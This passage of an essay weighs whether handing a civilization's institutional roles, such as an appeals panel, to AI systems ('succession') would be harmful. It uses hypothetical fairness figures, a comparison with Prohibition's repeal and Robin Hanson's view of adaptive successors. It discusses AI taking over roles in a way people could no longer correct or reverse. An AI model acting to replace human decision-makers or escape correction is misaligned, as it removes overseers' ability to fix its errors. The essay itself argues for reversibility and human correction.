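The neuron argument describes one way of keeping certain properties, which is to keep the organization the same. It leaves open whether a society that changes its organization will lose what it valued, keep it or end up with something better. Reformers in 1872 didn't need an argument about keeping the organization the same, because they could point to the tenants who had lost their homes. People who favor an AI panel can make their case in the same way, by pointing to appellants whom the old panel failed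 and showing that the new one would treat them better.

Ordinary reform also has a safeguard that a handover might remove, which is that people can undo a reform after living with it. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, and its people still had the power to end the ban in 1933. Some human reorganizations take that power away, as when an elected leader abolishes elections, and few people would defend them on the grounds that institutions often change. A handover would be much more like ordinary reform if people could still take the roles back and were trained to fill them.

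### What defenders and critics still have to show

The failure of the neuron analogy removes one reason to think that handing a civilization's roles to AI would be harmless, but it doesn't show that doing so would cause harm. Defenders of succession, the view that AI should eventually take over from people, have other arguments.

Defenders of succession can argue that AI systems would have better values. Suppose the officials allow 45% of appeals from people who speak fluently and 35% from people with the same injuries who speak with a foreign accent, while an AI allows 42% from both groups. This counts in the AI's favor. But to justify succession, defenders would have to show that the AI would stay fair once people could no longer correct it. They would also have to explain why it needs to replace the officials when it could point out the gap and let them fix it. That would be easier to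 explain if officials had ignored such warnings for years.

Another argument is that AI successors would adapt better. In Daniel Faggella's interview *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilizations robust. Unless we radically change course, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it. Even if he is right about the danger, the successor could be another human culture. Human cultures have survived plagues, famines and wars, but no society of AI systems has yet had to survive a crisis. Adaptability also doesn't make a successor worth having, since bacteria adapt extremely well and nobody would give them a civilization's roles.

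Critics of a handover also need to identify a link that it would break, show what harm would follow, and compare that harm with what people suffer under their current institutions. They must also explain why a less drastic remedy wouldn't be enough. For example, a critic who objects that three copies of an AI never dissent has to consider whether it would be enough to send a random tenth of their decisions to human judges.

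If the trial found that about eight people in 10,000 lost twice under all four arrangements, critics would have to give up the objection about repeated mistakes, at least for this panel and tribunal. They could still argue that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. But the trial couldn't test that claim, and the record of oil states supports only part of it.
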